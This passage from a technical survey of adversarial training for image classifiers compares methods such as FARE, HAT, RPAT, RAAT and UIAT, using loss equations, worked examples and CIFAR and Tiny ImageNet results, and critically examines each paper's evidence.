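where $h_c$ is the original image encoder. The original image is itself within the limit, so a small loss also keeps its features close to their old values. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that this preserves the comparisons with text. If an image's features have a length of 10 and fine-tuning moves them by 0.5, their cosine similarity with any phrase changes by at most 0.1. Other models that use CLIP's features can then adopt the new encoder without retraining. In LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images, the average score over four captioning and question-answering tasks was 76.2 with the original encoder, 65.0 with FARE and 55.2 with TeCoA. Under attacks at 4/255, the limit used to train both robust encoders, the scores were 1.0, 26.3 and 24.0.

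Later tests confirm FARE's advantage in clean accuracy but not always its robustness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports average clean accuracy over 14 datasets of 62.03% for CLIP and 59.45% for FARE. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) tested encoders fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255. On a flower dataset, FARE had 41.01% clean accuracy and TeCoA had 27.78%, but under ten-step PGD at the same limit, their accuracy fell to 0.62% and 3.88%. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tries to combine the strengths of FARE and TeCoA by training one encoder with each method and merging their weights. FARE also leaves the text encoder unprotected, which *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) addresses.

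### Learning from a clean and a robust teacher

A clean network cannot teach a student to classify attacked images, so some methods add a second, robust teacher. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) tests two variants of a method in which a student network copies a robust teacher's predictions and features. In the first variant, the student learns its predictions for clean images from a clean teacher instead. In the second, it also copies the clean teacher's features. With a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 83.25% to 84.08% in the first variant and 84.02% in the second, so copying the clean features did not improve it further. Accuracy under AutoAttack stayed within 0.2 points of the original 51.81%. On CIFAR-100, the second variant did slightly better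 than the first on both measures, with 59.45% clean and 28.79% robust accuracy, but its robust accuracy was 0.25 points below the original method's. Both variants took about 1.5 times as long to train.

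## HAT: limiting how far the decision boundary is pushed away

Helper-based Adversarial Training (HAT) uses a clean network's mistakes, whereas LBGAT, vanilla feature distillation and ARREST use its ability to classify unmodified images well. HAT adds a third term to the TRADES loss. This term trains the robust network to give a wrong label to an image moved twice as far as the attack moved it. The wrong label is the class that the clean network predicts for the attacked image.

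Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) proposed this term in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off* because they found that adversarial training moves parts of the decision boundary too far away. They presented a shorter version of the paper, *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, at a workshop in 2021.

### Margins larger than robustness requires

Let $r$ be the perturbation that an attack finds for an image $x$. We can measure the margin along $r$ as the smallest multiple $t$ at which the prediction for $x + t\,r$ differs from the prediction for $x$. If $t = 1$, the boundary passes through the attacked image, so robustness in this direction requires $t > 1$. If $t = 3$, an attacker could move the image almost three times as far along $r$ without changing the prediction.

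Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli examined how a network's decision boundary changes during adversarial training. They found an unwarranted increase in the margin along certain adversarial directions and concluded that it lowers accuracy. If they are right, the network gives up some clean accuracy for robustness to changes larger than the limit, which the usual tests never measure. (RPAT, a method from 2025, starts from an opposing diagnosis.)

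The TRADES loss does not stop this growth. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. The attack has failed, but the KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.23. At a weight of 6, it adds 1.36 to the loss, while the cross-entropy on the original image adds 0.11. Training therefore keeps raising the correct class's probability on the attacked image, which tends to move the boundary further out.

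Plain adversarial training behaves similarly. *MMA Training* (2018) shows that when an image's margin is larger than the perturbation limit, training at that limit maximises a lower bound on the margin, so the margin can keep growing after the image is already safe. The paper proposes setting a separate limit for each image, equal to its current margin. This method aims to maximise the average margin, whereas HAT tries to stop margins from growing too large.

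### How HAT makes a helper example

HAT first trains a clean network on unmodified images and freezes it. The robust network then trains as follows:

1. For each image $x$, use PGD to find the perturbation $r$ within the limit that changes the robust network's predictions most.
2. Pass the attacked image $x + r$ through the clean network and record the class it predicts, $\tilde y$.
3. Double the perturbation to form the helper example, $x + 2r$, and give it the label $\tilde y$.
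4. Compute the loss from the original image, the attacked image and the helper example, and update the robust network.

If a pixel's red value is 120 and the attack raises it to 128, the red value in the helper example is 136. With the usual attack limit of 8/255, a helper example can differ from the original by up to 16/255. If the picture shows a dog and the clean network classifies the attacked version as a cat, the robust network learns to classify the helper example as a cat.

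With $p$ for the robust network's probabilities and $c_i$ for the clean network's logits, the full loss is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p_y(x) + \beta \, D_{KL}\big(p(x) \,\|\, p(x+r)\big) - \gamma \log p_{\tilde y}(x+2r) \Big], \qquad \tilde y = \arg\max_i c_i(x+r)$$

The first two terms are the TRADES loss. The third is the cross-entropy on the helper example, and its weight $\gamma$ is small. To compare HAT with their own method, Yang and colleagues trained it with $\beta = 4$, using $\gamma = 0.25$ on CIFAR-10 and $\gamma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-100.

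In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) added the helper term to a method for detecting images that belong to none of the training classes. They followed HAT's training procedure, which runs for 50 epochs with a ten-step attack, and varied $\gamma$. The effect of $\gamma$ followed no clear pattern, but $\gamma = 0.5$ gave the best robust accuracy, which they say agrees with Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli's results.

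The label has to come from a clean network because a robust network should still predict "dog" for the attacked image, not a neighbouring class. Yang and colleagues consider the need for a pretrained network a disadvantage of HAT because it makes the method harder to implement.

HAT adds a modest amount of computation to TRADES. With a ten-step attack, TRADES uses ten forward and backward passes to find the perturbation and two more to update the weights. HAT adds one forward and backward pass for the helper example and one forward pass through the clean network, an increase of roughly a tenth if the two networks are the same size. Training the clean network takes one forward and backward pass per image in each epoch, about a twelfth of the computation in a TRADES epoch.

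### Where the boundary settles in one dimension

Put the original image at 0 on a line, the attacked image at 1 and the helper example at 2. Suppose there are two classes, the boundary is at $m$, and the probability of the correct class at position $t$ is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{4(t-m)}}$$

This probability is 0.5 at the boundary and falls as $t$ increases. The TRADES terms favour the correct class at 0 and similar outputs at 0 and 1. The helper term favours the other class at 2. With Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 weights, the terms have these values:

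| Boundary $m$ | TRADES terms | Helper term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.430 | 0.005 | 2.435 |
| 1.5 | 0.461 | 0.032 | 0.492 |
| 1.9 | 0.098 | 0.128 | 0.227 |
| 2.5 | 0.009 | 0.532 | 0.541 |
| 3.0 | 0.001 | 1.005 | 1.006 |

The TRADES terms keep falling as the boundary moves away, but the helper term rises, so the total is lowest at a distance of about 1.9. Doubling $\gamma$ to 0.5 reduces this distance only to about 1.8. Even with the helper term, the boundary settles almost twice as far away as robustness at the training limit requires.

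The result depends on the slope of the probability curve being fixed. If the network could make the curve steeper, it could bring all three terms close to zero with the boundary anywhere between 1 and 2. A real network can change both the slope and the position, and many other images also affect where its boundary lies.

### Why a smaller margin can raise clean accuracy

The helper term plausibly helps by keeping the network from ignoring features that an attack can change. Classifying the helper example as a cat does not directly help with any real photograph of a cat, because the example is an image of a dog with added noise.

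Consider a network with two classes that adds up evidence from an animal's outline and its texture, and predicts the correct class if the total is positive. In one training image, the outline contributes 3 and the texture contributes $s$. An attack at the limit changes the texture's contribution to $-s$, and moving the image twice as far changes it to $-3s$. The three totals are

$$x: \; 3+s, \qquad x+r: \; 3-s, \qquad x+2r: \; 3-3s$$

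The prediction for the attacked image is correct if $s$ is below 3. The KL term is smallest at $s = 0$, where the network does not use texture and the attack has no effect. The helper term favours a negative total at $x + 2r$, which requires $s$ to be above 1, so it sets a lower limit on how much the network uses texture.

Now compare $s = 0$ with $s = 1.5$ on three test images whose textures all point to the correct class:

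| Outline's contribution | Total at $s = 0$, clean / attacked | Total at $s = 1.5$, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (clear) | 3 / 3 | 4.5 / 1.5 |
| −1 (misleading) | −1 / −1 | 0.5 / −2.5 |
| 1 (weak) | 1 / 1 | 2.5 / −0.5 |

Both networks classify the first image correctly with and without the attack. Using texture corrects the prediction on the second image when it is clean, and doesn't reduce robustness because the network that doesn't use texture already misclassifies this image under attack. On the third image, using texture makes a robust prediction vulnerable. The helper term can therefore raise clean accuracy on some images without reducing robustness, but it reduces robustness on others. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger on real data.

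### What the clean network's label assumes

HAT restricts the margin only when the clean network misclassifies the attacked image. The attack targets the robust network, so the clean network may still classify the image correctly. In that case $\tilde y$ is the correct class, and the helper term enlarges the margin by training the robust network to keep predicting that class at twice the perturbation limit. This may happen often early in training, when the robust network has learned little and perturbations computed against it are less likely to fool another network.

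The clean network should also predict a class that plausibly borders the true one. If the perturbation moves a dog towards "cat" in the robust network but the clean network classifies the result as a truck, the helper term creates a "truck" region next to the dog. This prediction may reflect a quirk of the clean network rather than any resemblance between dogs and trucks. CIFAR-100 leaves more room for such mistakes because each image has 99 possible wrong labels.

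This problem affects LBGAT less because it uses the clean network's logits for the original image rather than the attacked image. HAT also uses only the top class, so a prediction of "cat" has the same effect whether "cat" scored barely higher than "fox" or was nearly certain.

### Robustness beyond the training limit

Adversarial training assumes that a small change should not alter an image's label. HAT follows this assumption up to the perturbation limit but trains the network against it at twice the limit, where a person would usually still see a dog in the helper example. Kannan and colleagues treated perturbations of 16/255, the size of a HAT helper's perturbation on CIFAR-10, as small enough for ImageNet attacks.

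If a network fitted every helper label perfectly, $x + 2r$ would be a successful adversarial example for every image whose attacked version fooled the clean network, so the network would be vulnerable on those images at 16/255. In the one-dimensional example, a boundary at 1.9 stops an attack limited to 12/255 but not one limited to 16/255. Without the helper term, the boundary could lie at 3, which would stop both. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe the intended result similarly, as a network whose output changes little under attacks up to the limit but may change more beyond it.

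This trade-off is reasonable if larger perturbations do not matter, as on benchmarks with a fixed limit of 8/255. But a real attacker is not bound by that limit, which is a convention rather than the point at which people start to notice a change. A test at the training limit cannot detect a loss of robustness beyond it, so a fair comparison of HAT with TRADES needs attacks at several larger limits as well.

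HALO offers some indirect evidence about such attacks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested how well it detects unfamiliar images under perturbations of many sizes. It did better than the competing methods at every limit except 1/255, where one of them was slightly ahead against one type of attack. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of the helper term, because HALO also trains on attacked images from outside the known classes, which TRADES does not. It also measured detection rather than classification.

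### HAT against TRADES under the same training recipe

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves accuracy without compromising robustness. Yang and colleagues tested the helper term's effect more directly by training TRADES and HAT with the same recipe. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255. Each table entry gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Training data and network | TRADES | HAT |
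|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 85.86% / 54.31% | 86.98% / 54.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.41% / 49.63% | 83.05% / 49.60% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 62.23% / 29.07% | 60.42% / 29.42% |
| CIFAR-10 + 500,000 photographs, WideResNet-28-10 | 90.47% / 60.57% | 91.50% / 60.96% |
| CIFAR-10 + 500,000 photographs, ResNet-18 | 87.67% / 56.24% | 88.98% / 56.40% |
| CIFAR-10 + 1 million generated images, ResNet-18 | 83.46% / 54.22% | 86.09% / 55.44% |

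On CIFAR-10, HAT has higher clean accuracy than TRADES in every row and about the same or slightly higher robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues used a KL weight of 6 for TRADES and 4 for HAT, so the lower weight may explain some of the gain in clean accuracy. But lowering the weight alone should also reduce robustness, and robustness did not fall, so the helper term probably contributed.

The WideResNet-34-10 that Yang and colleagues trained with plain adversarial training had almost exactly the same clean accuracy as HAT and was 0.65 points less robust. In this comparison, HAT's gain in clean accuracy over TRADES only recovers what TRADES loses relative to plain adversarial training.

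Stochastic weight averaging, which was part of the recipe, also narrowed HAT's lead over TRADES in clean accuracy. Without it, HAT had 87.53% and TRADES 85.48%, a difference of 2.05 points instead of 1.12. HAT then also beat plain adversarial training, by 0.65 points of clean accuracy and 2.03 points of robust accuracy. The benefit of the helper term therefore depends on what else is in the recipe, and it may overlap with the benefit of weight averaging.

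On CIFAR-100, HAT reduced clean accuracy, which it was designed to improve, by 1.81 points. It gained 0.35 points of robustness, little more than the standard error of 0.25 for TRADES. Poor helper labels are one possible cause, since the clean network can predict many more wrong classes. An unsuitable $\gamma$ is another, and the experiment does not separate the two.

### Does extra data make the helper term unnecessary?

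Raghunathan and colleagues argued that part of the trade-off comes from having too few training images. Excessive margins are consistent with this explanation, because a boundary can move far through a region that contains no training images. More images should then fill some of these regions and leave less for the helper term to correct.

In Yang and colleagues' results, HAT's lead over TRADES in clean accuracy grew with extra data. On a ResNet-18, the lead was 0.64 points without extra data, 1.31 points with 500,000 extra photographs and 2.63 points with a million generated images. The networks trained on extra data also used a different activation function and a different kind of weight averaging, so the increase may have other causes. But if the helper term only compensated for missing data, the lead should have shrunk.

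With the 500,000 photographs, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report 89.02% clean accuracy and 57.67% accuracy under AutoAttack. The robust accuracy is 1.27 points higher than Yang and colleagues obtained for HAT on a ResNet-18. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli used a slightly different version of that architecture and batches twice as large. When Yang and colleagues made the same two changes to their own method, its robust accuracy rose by 1.24 points, so these differences probably explain the gap, rather than a failure to reproduce HAT.

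### Some classes lose while the average rises

Yang and colleagues also object that HAT makes accuracy less even across classes. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, HAT raised average clean accuracy from 85.69% to 86.74% but lowered worst-class accuracy from 67.10% to 65.40%. Under ten-step PGD, average accuracy rose from 57.38% to 57.92%, while worst-class accuracy fell from 27.10% to 24.20%.

If the same class was worst for both methods, the other nine gained an average of about 1.4 points of clean accuracy. The helper labels could produce this pattern, because a class that closely resembles another, as cats resemble dogs, may often lose more of its region to its neighbour than a distinctive class does. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their measurements show that average accuracy can rise while accuracy falls on the images that were already hardest to classify.

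### Other ways to limit the margin

In *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2022) address the same problem as HAT. They argue that an adversarially trained network extends each class too far, so that clean images of one class mix with attacked images of another. Their method makes finer-grained adversarial examples. The attack takes the margin into account for images that the network classifies correctly, and misclassified images receive a stronger loss. A well-trained network also guides the robust one.

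HAT keeps the usual attacked image and adds a wrongly labelled one beyond it. Liang and colleagues instead change the attacked image itself, which avoids teaching the network a label that a person would reject. But their training algorithm must estimate how close each image is to the decision boundary, and that distance changes as the network learns.

*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) also uses helper examples, but takes them from close to the decision boundary instead of from twice the attack distance. It addresses robust overfitting, in which continued training raises clean accuracy but lowers robust accuracy on test images. Existing remedies, such as perturbing the network's weights during training, tend to reduce clean accuracy more than standard adversarial training does. The helper examples are meant to recover this accuracy with only a small loss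 of robustness. Creating them takes only one extra forward pass because the training attack already passes near the boundary.

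## RPAT and Robust Alignment: asking for less consistency near the boundary

Several of the methods above focus most on images that the network fails to defend, on the assumption that it has not learned them well enough. MART and the method of Yang and colleagues do this by giving such images a larger weight. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) claim that adversarial training instead learns these hard examples too well. Their method, Robust Perception Adversarial Training (RPAT), allows the network's outputs to change under attack, but encourages them to change gradually. Wang is also the first author of *Robust Alignment* (2026), which takes the idea further.

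### The measurement behind the claim

Wang and Liu perturbed CIFAR-10 test images by up to 8/255 and measured the mean squared difference between a ResNet-18's logits for the original and perturbed images. They averaged this difference separately over the images the network still classified correctly after the perturbation and over those it misclassified.

| Training images | Perturbation in the test | Images with the larger change in logits |
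|---|---|---|
| Clean | Random noise | Misclassified |
| With random noise | Random noise | Misclassified, by a smaller amount |
| Attacked with PGD | 20-step PGD | Correctly classified |

The order also reversed after adversarial training on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18 (a ResNet-18 with its layers arranged slightly differently) and on Tiny ImageNet with a WideResNet-34-10.

If perturbing an image barely moves its logits but still changes its prediction, the decision boundary must be close to the image. Wang and Liu conclude that making the clean and perturbed outputs even more alike would help little. They argue that doing so teaches the network to ignore the perturbation as noise, although it carries information about where the boundary should go. The boundary then ends up too close to some images, which makes the boundary more complicated and lowers accuracy on new images.

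The measurement supports a weaker claim than this. The reversal appears only where both the training and the test perturbation change, so it might come from using PGD at test time rather than from adversarial training. Testing the adversarially trained network with random noise would separate the two explanations.

The misclassified group also includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack. Wang and Liu's adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD. About 17 of its 49 points of error under attack, roughly a third, therefore probably come from these images, which are misclassified without any change in the logits.

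A more basic problem is that small changes on failed images may just mean that the network was unsure about them from the start. Suppose an attack lowers the gap, meaning the correct class's logit minus the highest wrong logit, by half its size plus 1 on every image. A gap of 6 falls to 2 and the prediction survives, while a gap of 1 falls to −0.5 and the prediction fails. The gap changes by 4 on the defended image and by only 1.5 on the failed one, which matches Wang and Liu's finding. As a share of the starting gap, however, the changes are 67% and 150%, so by that measure the failed image is less stable.

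### The Robust Perception term

Let $\Delta = x' - x$ be the perturbation and $h$ the network's logits or features. Wang and Liu define Robust Perception as

$$\| h(x + \alpha\Delta) - h(x) \| = \alpha \, \| h(x') - h(x) \| \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in [0,1]$$

A quarter of the perturbation should cause a quarter of the total change. For training, they pick one intermediate image, $\tilde x = x + \alpha\Delta$, and compare the rate of change of the logits before and after it:

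$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ -\log p_y(x') + \lambda \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left( \frac{z_i(\tilde x) - z_i(x)}{\alpha} - \frac{z_i(x') - z_i(\tilde x)}{1-\alpha} \right)^2 \right]$$

The experiments use $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, which puts $\tilde x$ halfway between the clean image and the attacked image. The term for each class is then 16 times the squared difference between the logit at $\tilde x$ and the average of the logits at the clean and attacked images.

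Suppose the dog logit is 4 for the original image and 1 for the attacked one. If it is 2.5 at the halfway point, the logit falls steadily and the term is zero. If it is still 3.5 there, most of the drop comes in the second half, and the term is 16. Adversarial logit pairing would add a penalty of 9 in both cases, because it compares only the original and attacked images.

The term would also be zero if the logit were 4 at all three points, so it allows the outputs to change without requiring them to. Wang and Liu add it to existing losses without changing the other terms, so TRADES with RPAT still contains the KL term that pulls clean and adversarial outputs together. Plain adversarial training has no such term, so RPAT adds a new constraint there. Adding RPAT doesn't remove the pressure that Wang and Liu blame for the trade-off in either case.

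They also prove that a network with this property has no curvature along the perturbation, and argue that its slope (the Jacobian, or matrix of first derivatives) stays nearly constant, which limits how fast its outputs can change. The second argument is incomplete because equal slopes along one perturbation do not imply equal slopes in other directions. A constant slope can also be steep. A logit that falls in a straight line from 4 to −4 satisfies the definition, so robustness still has to come from the cross-entropy on the attacked image.

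RPAT needs little extra computation. Plain adversarial training with a ten-step attack takes eleven forward and backward passes per batch, and RPAT adds two more, one for the original images and one for the halfway images.

### RPAT's results

Wang and Liu added the term to four methods on a ResNet-18. One of them, Consistency-AT, trains a network to give similar predictions for the attacked copies of two random crops or flips of the same image. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, averaged over three runs.

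| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 82.92% / 46.74% | 56.56% / 25.02% | 46.32% / 17.07% |
| + RPAT | 83.20% / 48.00% | 58.22% / 24.88% | 47.68% / 17.77% |
| TRADES | 79.67% / 47.62% | 55.39% / 24.51% | 46.75% / 16.60% |
| + RPAT | 80.02% / 47.47% | 57.50% / 25.05% | 48.77% / 16.92% |
| MART | 77.93% / 46.70% | 49.83% / 25.00% | 39.70% / 17.18% |
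| + RPAT | 75.44% / 47.03% | 50.72% / 25.34% | 41.76% / 17.79% |
| Consistency-AT | 83.42% / 47.72% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 46.54% / 17.60% |
| + RPAT | 84.12% / 48.98% | 60.33% / 26.31% | 49.74% / 18.84% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise in nine of the twelve comparisons. The clear exception is MART on CIFAR-10, which loses 2.49 points of clean accuracy. Clean accuracy usually improves more than robustness does, but the CIFAR-10 baselines are weak. Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES alone that scored over two points higher on both measures than TRADES with RPAT does in these comparisons.

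Wang and Liu also added the term to ReBAT and called the combination RPAT++. ReBAT, a 2023 method, treats adversarial training as a game between the network and the attacker and tries to keep the two in balance. It averages the network's weights during training and lowers the learning rate less sharply than usual.

| Network and data | ReBAT | RPAT++ |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 82.09% / 50.72% | 82.63% / 51.00% |
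| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 56.13% / 27.60% | 56.84% / 27.68% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 85.25% / 54.78% | 86.76% / 54.97% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 with CutMix | 86.66% / 55.64% | 87.57% / 55.79% |

CutMix pastes part of one training image into another. RPAT++ gains between 0.5 and 1.5 points of clean accuracy, but at most 0.3 points of robustness. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, the one with the highest accuracy under 20-step PGD. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, the two PreActResNet-18s are almost equally robust, with 50.71% and 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack, but RPAT++ still has 0.71 points more clean accuracy.

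Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ worked well among the values that Wang and Liu tried. Replacing the squared error with the KL divergence or the cosine distance made little difference, as did replacing the logits with features from one of the two preceding layers. All these variants apply the term to every image, so comparing them tests the method's settings but not the diagnosis.

### Robust Alignment and the images near the boundary

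The 2026 paper starts from a disagreement over how to train on images that a network only just classifies correctly. Some methods give these images more weight, and others, such as the one in *MMA Training*, weaken the attack on them. Wang and colleagues tested how much these images matter by training ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10. They called a correctly classified image a boundary sample if an attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could change the network's prediction.

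They then reduced the perturbation on the boundary samples to 0.8/255 or to zero, and kept the full attack on the other correctly classified images. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and a suitable reduction raised clean accuracy. When they weakened the attack on the other images instead, robustness fell sharply.

Group size could explain part of this contrast. If few images lie within 0.8/255 of the boundary, changing how the network trains on them will have little effect, whatever their role. A fairer control would weaken the attack on an equally large random sample of the remaining images.

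Wang and colleagues conclude that fully attacked boundary samples contain no pattern that the network can learn and apply to new images. Training on them breaks up the decision boundary without adding robustness, and can give similar inputs very different internal representations. The paper proposes a target called Robust Alignment, in which every layer's output changes in proportion to the perturbation as long as the predicted class stays the same. It extends Robust Perception from one layer to all layers and fixes the direction of the change as well as its size.

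### How RAAT trains

The paper treats this target as a principle, and its method, Robust Alignment Adversarial Training (RAAT), approaches it indirectly. For each training image:

1. Attack the image with a limit of 0.8/255.
2. If the prediction is still correct, compute the cross-entropy on an example attacked at the full 8/255. If not, compute it on the weakly attacked one.
3. Make two random crops or flips of the image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and attack each at 8/255 to get $x_1'$ and $x_2'$.
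4. Blend the two attacked images with a random weight $\mu$ and compare the network's prediction for the blend with the same blend of its predictions for $x_1$ and $x_2$.
5. Update the network on the sum of the two losses.

The loss in step 4 applies only to images that the network classifies correctly without an attack:

$$\lambda \, D_{JS}\big( p(\mu x_1' + (1-\mu) x_2') \,\|\, \mu\, p(x_1) + (1-\mu)\, p(x_2) \big)$$

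$D_{JS}$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint, so their order doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues call this term DICAR and use $\lambda = 1$. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 on one crop and 0.7 on the other, an equal blend of the attacked crops should get 0.8.

This target uses predictions for unattacked images. If the two crops and their attacks are the same, the blend is $x'$ and the term becomes $D_{JS}(p(x') \,\|\, p(x))$. This closely resembles the TRADES term, so DICAR still pulls adversarial predictions towards clean ones. Wang and colleagues' proof that the term penalises curvature holds only as the perturbation limit approaches zero, so it does not cover an attack at 8/255.

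They also show mathematically that, for data drawn from two normal distributions, enough unlabelled examples close the gap between clean and robust error. Those examples are new samples from the same distributions, whereas RAAT has only crops and flips of its existing training images, which contain much less new information.

### RAAT's ablations and results

With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, weakening the attack on boundary samples and adding DICAR each improved both clean and robust accuracy. The cut-off for boundary samples also affected the results, and Wang and colleagues suggest that tuning it might improve them further, especially across datasets with different numbers of classes. RAAT was most robust with $\lambda$ between 1 and 3, whereas TRADES and MART did best at about 6 to 8.

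The gain in robustness from the weaker attack is odd, because the earlier experiment found almost no effect. Misclassified images may explain the difference. In the earlier experiment, they were used in training without any attack. RAAT applies the weaker attack to every image that fails the test in step 1, including nearly all the images that the network already misclassifies, while plain adversarial training attacks those images at full strength. Some of RAAT's gain may come from attacking misclassified images less strongly, as *MMA Training* also proposed, and the ablation does not separate this from the effect of the boundary samples.

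The main results use the same baselines as the RPAT paper and add a WideResNet-28-10. RAAT++ is a variant that uses MART's losses.

| Data and network | Plain adversarial training | Consistency-AT | RAAT | RAAT++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% | 79.70% / 47.50% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% | 82.80% / 52.10% |
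| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% | 53.12% / 25.32% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% | 58.30% / 28.52% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32% / 17.07% | 46.54% / 17.60% | 46.77% / 17.88% | 41.69% / 17.21% |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet | 47.79% / 20.00% | 50.12% / 20.64% | 49.32% / 21.30% | 47.96% / 22.12% |

RAAT is more robust than plain adversarial training in every row, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, but on the WideResNet its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 is practically the same. Its lead over Consistency-AT is often within the variation between runs. With a ResNet-18, the older combination of Consistency-AT and RPAT beats RAAT on both clean and robust accuracy on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, for example, it reaches 84.12% clean and 48.98% robust accuracy.

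RAAT performs better when combined with ReBAT. On a PreActResNet-18, the combination reaches 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 56.92% and 28.08% on CIFAR-100. The comparison lists RPAT at 82.27% and 50.75% on CIFAR-10, lower than the 82.63% and 51.00% that Wang and Liu published for RPAT++, and the difference is unexplained. With the lower figures, RPAT's lead over ReBAT shrinks to 0.18 points of clean accuracy and 0.03 points of robust accuracy.

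Neither paper reports an attack designed against its own method. AutoAttack is still a reasonable test, because both methods change only the training and leave nothing unusual in the trained network. On CIFAR-10, RPAT's gain over plain adversarial training is larger under AutoAttack (1.26 points) than under 20-step PGD (0.68), the opposite of what gradient masking would produce. RAAT's lead shrinks from 3.16 points under 100-step PGD to 1.20 under AutoAttack. RPAT straightens the outputs only along the path that the training attack finds, so a tailored attack should search in other directions, with many random restarts.

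### Are over-learned examples the same as excessive margins?

Over-learned examples and HAT's excessive margins are different phenomena because they concern different images. If an attack within the perturbation limit changes a correct prediction, the boundary lies within that limit in the direction of the attack, whereas an excessive margin means the boundary lies far beyond it.

One misplaced boundary could still produce both. If training pushes the boundary too far from the dogs, it moves closer to the cats, and the model misclassifies more cats under attack. This resembles the mixing of classes that Liang and colleagues describe. They found that training with a larger perturbation limit gives more images excessive margins, especially images near the boundary.

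The two diagnoses imply different effects of a successful remedy. If excessive margins are the problem, the remedy should shorten the margins of well-defended images and make the network less robust to attacks larger than 8/255. If over-learning is the problem, the margins of the failed images should grow, and there is no particular reason to expect less robustness to larger attacks. Neither paper measures margins before and after its remedy or tests its networks against attacks larger than 8/255.

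The experiment on boundary samples comes closest to distinguishing the two accounts. If over-learning harms robustness, as Wang and Liu hold, training less hard on these images should have improved robustness, but it stayed about the same. Liang and colleagues' account would predict this combination of higher clean accuracy and equal robustness. But the same result would be expected if the network cannot defend these images under either treatment, so that attacking them at full strength during training adds no robustness.

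Other explanations do not involve the position of the boundary. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared the adversarial losses of 500 training images on a WideResNet-28-10 and a ResNet-18. The rank correlation was 0.78, so the difficulty seems to lie largely in the images. The paper suggests that a label which assigns all the probability to one class is too certain for the difficult images. Waseda and colleagues blame conflicting gradients and mixed normalisation statistics for the accuracy lost to matching terms. Both could affect RPAT, because its added term has no stop-gradient and compares clean and attacked images in one network.

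One could test over-learning directly by applying the Robust Perception term only to images that fail under attack, then only to images that survive it, and measuring the margins of both groups. If most of the gain came from applying the term to images that survive, over-learning of hard examples could not be the main reason the method works. Wang and Liu applied the term to all images, because sorting them takes extra computation and well-defended images should also have the property it encourages.

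## UIAT: pulling adversarial examples towards confidently classified ones

TRADES uses the network's prediction for an original image as the target for its attacked copy, so the target is wrong whenever the network misclassifies the original. Universal Inverse Adversarial Training (UIAT) first changes the original slightly to make the network more confident in the correct class, then uses the prediction for this changed image as the target. *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend* (Dong et al., CVPR 2023) introduced the method.

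### When the network misclassifies the original image

In a two-class problem, a network might give the correct class a probability of 0.3 on the original image and 0.2 on the attacked one, so both predictions are wrong. The KL divergence between them is only 0.03. It falls to zero once the probability on the attacked image reaches 0.3, even though that prediction is still wrong.

Adding a cross-entropy term for the attacked image, as UIAT does, may not be enough to correct the error. Let $q$ be the probability of the correct class on the attacked image, $t$ the target probability, and $\lambda$ the weight of the KL term. If the target stays fixed, the sum of the two terms is lowest at

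$$q = \frac{1 + \lambda t}{1 + \lambda}$$

With UIAT's weight of 3.5 and a target of 0.3, $q$ is 0.46, so the network still misclassifies the attacked image. If a small change to the original image raises the probability of its true class from 0.3 to 0.6, and 0.6 becomes the target, $q$ is 0.69 and the prediction is correct. At this weight, any target above 0.36 gives a correct prediction.

The target changes during training, because TRADES also trains the network to classify the original image correctly. The objection therefore applies mainly to images that the network keeps misclassifying. MART gives the KL term more weight on these images, which would be a mistake if the objection is right.

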